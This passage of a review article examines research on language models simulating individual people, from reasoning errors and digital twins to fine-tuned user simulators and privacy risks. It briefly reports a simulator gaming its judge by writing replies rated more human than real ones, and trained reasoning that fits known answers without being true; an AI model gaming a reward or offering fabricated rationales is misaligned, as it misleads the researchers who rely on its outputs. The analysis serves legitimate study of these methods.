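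More capable models generally slipped less often, which suggests that too much knowledge isn't the main problem. But the researchers selected moments when GPT-5.3-chat, which produced the original conversations, had already failed, so the comparison somewhat favours the other models. More reasoning didn't reliably help. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 slipped less on isolated questions but more in conversations. Xu and colleagues suggest that answering the teacher's questions can conflict with maintaining the child's misunderstanding.

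The evidence suggests that models can produce a known error if their training and instructions encourage it. It is less clear that they can reason as a novice does over many steps, because they could revert to the correct method at any step. Even when a model gives the expected wrong answer, it may have solved the problem correctly and then chosen the error. Its answer would then be useful for predicting what an unreflective person says, but it would not reproduce how that person thinks.

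### From a type of person to one individual

Weatherhead and colleagues' results concern types of people, such as those with low reflection scores. The two runs based on real participants' profiles could not show whether a model makes the same mistakes as a particular person, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no mistakes. Borchers and colleagues compared the model's words with an individual student's next utterance, but the prompts asked for a generic novice and the results combined all ten students. The studies of misconceptions used invented students, so they did not test whether a model can reproduce a real person's errors.

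In one task, Toubia and colleagues found that digital twins of real people always chose the textbook option, while the people themselves chose it about 30 percent of the time.

Even with a person's exact score, a model may not be able to infer how the person achieved it. In *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?*, Qiu, Brisebois and Sun (2025) used data from 106 people who had one minute to name words beginning with F. They gave models each person's age, education and number of correct words. Most models produced about the right number of words, but the simulated participants kept choosing the same words. The people produced 476 different words, while the most varied model that matched their scores, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, produced 226. Turning on thinking, which had helped some models imitate reasoning errors, reduced that number to 137.

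*InMind* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) used the game Avalon to test one person's reasoning directly. Six players receive secret roles, four good and two evil, and try to work out who is on which side from one another's words and votes. The researchers recruited 73 experienced players and chose one at random as the subject. This person commented on five games while watching from another player's position, then played 25 games and explained their thinking after each round. Each of 11 models wrote a profile of how the subject reasons, based on the commentary from the five watched games.

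The models then had to pick out the subject from the six anonymous players in each new game. DeepSeek-R1 did best, with 24 percent correct, while random guessing would average 17 percent. With only 25 games, a random guesser would do at least this well nearly a quarter of the time, so the result is weak evidence that any model recognised the subject's style. GPT-4o was right 16 percent of the time, the same as a method that simply compared wording.

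In another task, the researchers removed players' names from the subject's comments on each round, such as a suspicion that a certain player was evil, and asked the models to fill them in. DeepSeek-R1 got 50.3 percent right, and 51.7 percent when it could also see the subject's comments from the previous round. Most of the other models gained less than two points or did slightly worse, so they made little use of how the subject's thinking had developed. But a model could succeed without information about the individual, because the course of the game may make the missing name obvious. Replacing the profile with another player's would show how much the subject's own style contributed.

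The models also filled in names missing from the subject's post-game reflections. Their accuracy dropped sharply without the round-by-round comments, while human experts remained accurate. The game itself therefore contained the necessary information, but the models failed to use it. InMind shows this for only one person, whose style may have been unusually easy or hard to recognise, and all the models it tested date from 2025 or earlier.

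*Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to 217 AI researchers, using their publications as a record of how they think. The benchmark tests whether a model can apply a researcher's way of thinking to a different field and a later period, so copying familiar topics is less likely to work. It covers far more people than InMind, but published papers are a less direct record of reasoning than comments made during a game. Researchers usually write papers with colleagues and leave out the hesitations and wrong turns that Borchers and colleagues found in students' speech.

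## Training and retrieval methods aimed at one person

Most of the simulations so far used an ordinary model and a prompt. Other researchers train a model on records of what people said and did, or have it search one person's record for material relevant to the question. A model given thousands of people's answers mostly learns how people in general behave, whereas a model given one person's history can learn what sets that person apart.

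Three checks would help show whether a method captures the individual. Its predictions should beat the item mean, which is the same for everyone. They should get worse if the model receives someone else's record. They should also hold up on topics that the person's record doesn't cover, because otherwise the model may only be repeating what the person has said or done. Papers on these methods rarely report such checks.

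### Training on many people's answers

In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained the Socrates models on SocSci210, a dataset of 2.9 million examples that an AI agent converted from the files of 210 experiments. Each example contains a participant's demographics, the version of the experiment they saw, a question and their answer.

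The researchers tried three kinds of training on two small open models. In imitation, the model learns to give the participant's answer a higher probability. In imitation with reasoning, it also learns to write a short explanation before the answer. GPT-4o-mini wrote these explanations while able to see the participant's answer. In preference training, the model learns to favour the participant's answer over the answer someone with a different profile gave to the same question.

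The table shows how Qwen2.5-14B did on 40 experiments that were not in its training data. Distance measures how far the predicted answers would have to move, on a scale from 0 to 1, to match the human distribution.

| | Accuracy | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 72.9 | 0.205 |
| Imitation | 69.5 | 0.151 |
| Imitation with reasoning | 67.6 | 0.164 |
| Preference training | 74.0 | 0.181 |
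| GPT-4o, for comparison | 72.9 | 0.174 |
| Random answers | 61.2 | 0.203 |

Imitation brought the distribution of answers much closer to the human one but made predictions for individuals less accurate. Kolluri and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to the accuracy score, which is higher for typical answers than for realistically varied ones.

Preference training comes closest to rewarding a model for telling people apart, and it raised accuracy by about a point. But the personas contain only demographics, so the model can at most learn how demographic groups differ. Ahn and colleagues later found that the item mean was still more accurate than this version of Socrates.

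Richer personas would not fully solve the problem, because most of the error that training can remove comes from mispredicting the average answer, not from missing how individuals differ from it. Let σ be the standard deviation of people's answers to a question. If a model's average prediction is off by 0.5σ, correcting it removes 0.25σ² of squared error. Learning to predict people's deviations from the average with a correlation of 0.2, about what Columbia's twins achieved, removes only 0.04σ². Training to reduce total error therefore rewards correcting the average about six times as much as learning this much about individuals.

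The Socrates models stopped improving after training on about 10 percent of each experiment's participants. Kolluri and colleagues suspect that the models were too small to benefit from more. The result also fits this explanation, because a model that is mainly learning how people in general answer a question wouldn't need data from many participants.

This kind of training is most useful to a researcher who already has data on the same topic. When Llama 3 8B was trained on some versions of an experiment and tested on others, imitation with reasoning cut the distance from 0.219 to 0.063, but accuracy for individuals rose by less than a point.

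Centaur, which Binz and colleagues published in 2025, was trained on even less information about individuals. According to Kolluri and colleagues, its data doesn't include participants' demographics, so the model isn't trained to connect a choice with a description of the person who made it. This may be one reason Columbia's twins did not improve when the researchers built them on Centaur.

### Teaching a model to reason about users

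Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *OmniSimulator*, trained small models on the behaviour of 200 users of Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform. Given a user's history, the models predict how long the user will watch, what they will write to customer service, and actions such as liking a video or clicking an advertisement.

A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, wrote several chains of reasoning for each example. Each chain had to cover the user's general profile, their current interests and mood, how well the content suited them, whether the decision was deliberate or random, and the final prediction. The researchers discarded reasoning that led to the wrong prediction, kept the best of the rest, and trained the small model on 9,881 examples. They then tested it on other users of the same platform.

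| Training of Qwen3-8B | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 30.8 |
| Correct answers only | 31.6 |
| Free-form reasoning | 34.3 |
| Five-part reasoning, unfiltered | 37.4 |
| Five-part reasoning, filtered | 41.4 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 40.5 without special training, so the method let a much smaller model match it. The "correct answers only" version was trained on the same examples, so the choice of examples can't explain the gain. The part about the user's current state mattered most for yes-or-no actions. Removing it lowered the score of a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, on these actions from 28.8 to 19.7.

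But part of the improvement probably comes from better knowledge of people in general. Untrained models predict far too many likes and clicks, and Chen and colleagues credit much of the gain to correcting this. Learning that people ignore most of what they see improves the predictions for every user. The main results don't include a comparison with how the average user responds to the same video, which would show how much of the gain is personal.

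The filtering may also remove some of the choices that set a user apart from similar people. The researchers left out any example where none of the larger model's attempts predicted what the user did, and these were mainly difficult yes-or-no cases.

### Rewards for sounding like the person

A person could reply to the same message in many different ways, so there is no single correct reply. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, therefore rewarded a model for writing replies that are hard to tell from the real person's. They used conversations between people and chatbots, and discussions on Reddit.

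Their simulator, based on Qwen3-8B, receives some of a person's earlier messages, a summary of the person's traits and the current conversation. It writes four possible replies. A much larger model sees the person's earlier messages and compares each reply with the real one. It gives a score s from 1, if the real reply seems much more likely to be the person's, to 7, if the simulated one does. The reward is

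(min(s, 5) − 1) ÷ 6

and training makes replies with higher rewards more likely. The cap at 5 is there because, in early experiments, the simulator learned to write replies that the judge found more human than the real ones.

The researchers also showed 360 people some of a person's messages and asked them to pick that person's real reply from a pair. They chose the simulated reply 57 percent of the time in the chatbot conversations and 50 percent of the time on Reddit. For a model that had only learned to imitate replies, the figures were 49 and 41 percent.

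Since a perfect copy of the person would be chosen half the time, a figure of 57 percent suggests that the human judges were picking whichever reply seemed more natural rather than recognising the individual. The content of the replies supports this reading. In one version of the simulator, similarity to what the person had really written was only 4.7 out of 100 for chatbot conversations and 3.3 for Reddit. Replacing a person's messages with the short summary of their traits barely changed how human the replies seemed. Wang and colleagues conclude that a summary captures enough of someone's style for the replies to seem human, even if it doesn't help to reproduce what the person says. Content matters more than style to someone who wants to know the person's opinion.

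### Predicting someone's next action

*LongNAP* learns from one person's behaviour instead of their answers. Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, used 1.9 million phone screenshots from 20 people, covering four weeks in 2021. Another model turned the screenshots into about 360,000 short descriptions of actions. LongNAP then works in four steps:

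1. It reads the person's last 16 actions and writes a note about what they may be doing.
2. It uses the note to search a memory of its earlier notes and observations about that person.
3. It revises its reasoning and predicts the next eight actions.
4. During training, a judge model scores the prediction from 0 to 1 for similarity to what the person did. Training favours reasoning that leads to high scores, and the best reasoning goes into the memory.

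The researchers trained a separate LongNAP model for each person on the first two weeks of data and tested it on the fourth week. LongNAP scored 0.38 on average, compared with 0.27 for Gemini 3 Flash with examples from the person's past and 0.21 for a model that only learned to imitate the person's actions. About 17 percent of LongNAP's predictions scored at least 0.5, which roughly means the main activities were right.

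The researchers also trained one model on ten people and tested it on five others, whose past it could still search. It averaged 0.26 for these five, while models trained individually on each of the five averaged 0.38. The two tests used different data, but Gemini scored about the same on both (0.23 and 0.25). Most of LongNAP's advantage therefore seems to come from training on the person's own record.

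That record may mainly reveal routines. One participant used their phone almost entirely to fill in surveys, and even Gemini scored 0.42 for this person. Shaikh and colleagues don't compare LongNAP with a predictor that repeats the person's most common actions, or test whether knowing someone's phone habits helps predict their behaviour in an unfamiliar situation.

### Finding the relevant part of a record

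LongNAP's average score for five users fell from 0.38 to 0.32 when it couldn't search its memory, though the scores for two of them hardly changed. Searching a record could also help digital twins, whose personas contain hundreds of answers that are mostly irrelevant to any one question. Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Hwang and colleagues in which retrieving a person's relevant past opinions worked better than giving a model their demographics. This comparison alone doesn't show whether retrieving only the relevant opinions works better than supplying all of them.

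Similar wording is only a rough sign that a remark is relevant. A remark about a neighbour's drone may be better evidence of someone's view of street cameras than a remark about buying a camera. In *PersonaFactor*, Su, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to identify the kind of consideration that matters. They had a model explain why each of about 66,000 responses suited a particular user, then grouped the explanations into 13 factors, such as practical constraints and fit with the user's values.

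For a new request, the model drafts a response using all 13 factors and the relevant parts of the user's history. The method then removes one factor at a time and measures how much less likely the same draft becomes. A large drop suggests that the factor matters. A similar test measures the factor's influence on the model's judgement of which factors are relevant, and the final prompt includes only factors with high combined scores. The method outperformed retrieval alone on all four benchmarks, which included writing headlines and product reviews in a user's style.

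The test measures what matters to the model's own draft, so if the draft misunderstands the person, the method may select the factors that support the misunderstanding. Retrieval is also limited by what the record contains. If someone has never said anything about surveillance or privacy, a search will still return the closest match, which may mislead.

### Training one model for each group of similar writers

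Dahiya's Mixture-of-Minds system, Anacreon, divides a population into small groups. The published test used merchants who take card payments in person. An encoder first learns to recognise whether two public texts have the same author. It then assigns each text to the most similar of several hundred "seed" people, and each cluster gets its own small set of trained weights on top of Gemma 4 12B. Of the 420 clusters, 400 trained well enough to keep.

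The system therefore simulates clusters of similar writers rather than individuals. People who write alike may still disagree. Dahiya reports that some clusters contained conflicting statements, which left the model unable to determine whether an answer should be positive or negative.

The median cluster had an accuracy of 0.775 on rating questions. Dahiya calls this the state of the art because Columbia's twins scored 0.748 and Socrates 0.740, but those systems answered different questions about different people. The abstract calls the survey external, although a language model extracted the test questions and answers from the clusters' own later texts.

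The score would be easier to judge against a simple baseline, such as always choosing the midpoint. The test includes every non-neutral question twice, once with its meaning reversed, so the answers should balance around the midpoint. On a five-point scale, this baseline scores 0.75 when the true answer is 2 or 4, and 0.5 when it is 1 or 5. Anacreon probably does better, but the margin depends on how many answers were extreme or neutral.

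### Correcting a model with human answers

Researchers can also leave the language model unchanged and correct its answers afterwards. In *LLM human response alignment via multi-sample debiasing*, Jiang and Liu (2026) had eight models answer each question as each participant. They then trained a small neural network to predict the participant's real answer from the eight simulated ones, the wording of the question and the participant's profile.

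Earlier methods of this kind used only one simulated answer. Keeping all eight preserves information that an average would lose. For example, four answers of 1 and four of 7 have the same mean as eight answers of 4, but the split answers may need a different correction.

On Twin-2K-500, the correction reduced the average error by 24 percent compared with GPT-4o's uncorrected answers. Little of this reduction came from distinguishing between people, as the table shows.

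| Prediction based on | Reduction in error | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's answer, uncorrected | none | 0.285 |
| Question and profile only | 19% | 0.155 |
| Question, profile and one simulated answer | 21% | 0.245 |
| Question, profile and mean of eight | 23% | 0.294 |
| Question, profile and all eight | 24% | 0.298 |

Without any simulated answers, the network still achieved about three quarters of the improvement, even though it was much worse than GPT-4o at distinguishing between people. It had evidently learned the typical answer to each question. With all eight simulated answers, its correlation was barely higher than GPT-4o's.

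The results look better on OpinionQA, a collection of Pew survey questions, where the correlation rose from 0.158 to 0.465. Most of this gain also came without simulated answers; adding them raised the correlation only from 0.390 to 0.465. The test had about five people per question, too few for a reliable correlation on any single question.

The method also needs many human answers. The network for Twin-2K-500 trained on 133,368 of them, and the same people and questions appeared in the test. A researcher with a new question would have no such data. For population averages, though, Jiang and Liu tested their correction on 21 questions that were not in the training data, and it reduced the error by 44 percent.

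### What the papers leave untested

The table applies the three checks to each method. For conversations and phone use, the equivalent of the item mean is what a typical person would say or do in the same situation.

| | Beats the item mean? | Worse with a stranger's record? | Holds on topics absent from the record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socrates | No, as Ahn and colleagues found | Not reported | Tested on new experiments, but personas contain only demographics |
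| OmniSimulator | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Turing rewards | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| LongNAP | Not reported | Not reported, but worse when trained on other people | Not reported |
| PersonaFactor | Not among the baselines | Not among the baselines | Tested on new kinds of task, with the user's history |
| Mixture-of-Minds | Not reported | Unclear | Not reported |
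| Correction with human answers | Not reported | Not reported | Not tested for individuals |

The "unclear" entry refers to a "shuffle baseline" that Dahiya mentions but doesn't define. It might shuffle the answer options instead of the people. The LongNAP study also shuffled its data, but it changed only the order of each person's actions and didn't swap actions between people.

Wang and colleagues also tested their chat simulators on conversations in which users ask an assistant to complete tasks. The Turing-trained version still seemed the most human. However, it received several of each user's earlier task conversations, so the test doesn't show whether it could have used only their other chats to predict how they talk about tasks.

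Testing a model with a stranger's record needs no new data and would be especially informative for the Turing-trained simulators. If replies based on a stranger's messages fooled the judges as often as replies based on the person's own messages, the simulator would have learned to sound human without learning to sound like that particular person.

### Reasons written to fit a known answer

Several of these methods train a model on reasoning that another model wrote after being given the answer. For Socrates, GPT-4o-mini received a participant's answer and explained it as if predicting it. Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-8B explain why a user might have written a given reply. For OmniSimulator, the larger model received the real message when explaining what a user wrote, and an approximate range when explaining how long they watched. For likes and clicks, it received no answer, to keep it from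 reasoning backwards from the result.

Such an explanation can improve predictions without being true. One Socrates example concerns a participant who reacted very negatively to an electric car. The generated reasoning includes conservative politics, scepticism about climate change, the price and the needs of a family of four. These reasons are plausible for someone with that profile, but the participant may have disliked the car because they had nowhere to charge it.

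Training doesn't correct such mistakes, because it only checks whether the reasoning leads to the right answer. Suppose two neighbours both rate street cameras at 7, and a model writes that each of them wants burglars caught. That explanation is false for one of them, who instead trusts the city with the footage. But it leads to the right rating for both, so a filter that removes wrong predictions will keep it. The error appears only when the city limits how long it keeps the footage and the model wrongly predicts that both will become less supportive.

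Another method that Wang and colleagues tested makes this especially clear. It rewards reasoning z according to

log P(real reply | conversation, user, z) ÷ length of the reply

so any reasoning that makes the real reply more likely earns a higher reward, whether or not the person thought anything like it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their reasoning is not evidence of what users were thinking, and Shaikh and colleagues leave open whether LongNAP's is accurate.

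To check the reasons a model generates, researchers need the reasons people give themselves. For *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 1,058 people to use a chatbot for tasks of their choice and to note privately why they sent each message and what they thought of each reply. This produced 10,174 notes. In one example, someone asks for help preparing for a trip and privately notes that they are anxious because they have little experience of travelling abroad. They then note that the chatbot's checklist is too generic because it ignores the conference they are attending, but their next message only asks for a more structured plan.

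Jin and colleagues report that leading models have difficulty inferring these thoughts from the conversation. Adding the thoughts to the conversation improved predictions of what users did next by 41.7 percent in relative terms, so the thoughts contain information about the person that the model didn't get from the conversation. Reasoning that a model generates from the conversation can't add such information, though it can help the model make better use of what is already there.

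Su and colleagues are more optimistic, reporting that their method for explaining users' preferences recovers most of the reasons in ThoughtTrace. The two teams may have set different standards for a match. A general reason such as "wants help with a trip" is much easier to infer than a specific one such as "is nervous about travelling alone". Two graduate students judged 98 percent of a sample of the method's generated reasons to be valid, but they checked the reasons against each user's record and didn't ask the users.

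ThoughtTrace would allow a stricter test, in which researchers compare each generated reason with the user's own and with another user's reason for a similar message. If the generated reason matched both equally well, the model would have found a common reason for sending such a message rather than this user's particular reason. Users' notes are also an imperfect standard, because writing down a reason may change what someone does next.

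### The privacy cost

The records that seem most useful for predicting one person are also the most intrusive. LongNAP's 20 users spent an average of four and a half hours a day on their phones, and the screenshots captured their banking, shopping and messages. Messages also reveal things about the other people in the conversation, who may not know they are being recorded. Shaikh and colleagues kept the data on secure university servers and used a version of Gemini approved for health information. They admit that an ordinary user would find it hard to take these precautions.

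Anacreon infers people's age, income and psychological traits from their public writing, and Dahiya doesn't mention asking for their consent. Dahiya defends the system by saying that it learns about clusters and describes general tendencies, not private individuals. This defence weakens as the system gets better at predicting individuals, which is its stated goal.

A convincing simulation can also harm the person it copies. Wang and colleagues warn that criminals could use a simulator like theirs to impersonate someone or commit fraud on a large scale, and recommend watermarks and better tools for detecting AI-generated text. Their simulator needs only a small sample of someone's messages, which for many people is already public.

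Keeping personal data on the user's device would reduce some of these risks. Shaikh and colleagues suggest running the whole system locally or using a shared model that never trains on the user's data and only searches a private memory. The shared model would probably be less accurate, since the version of LongNAP trained on other people was only slightly better than Gemini.
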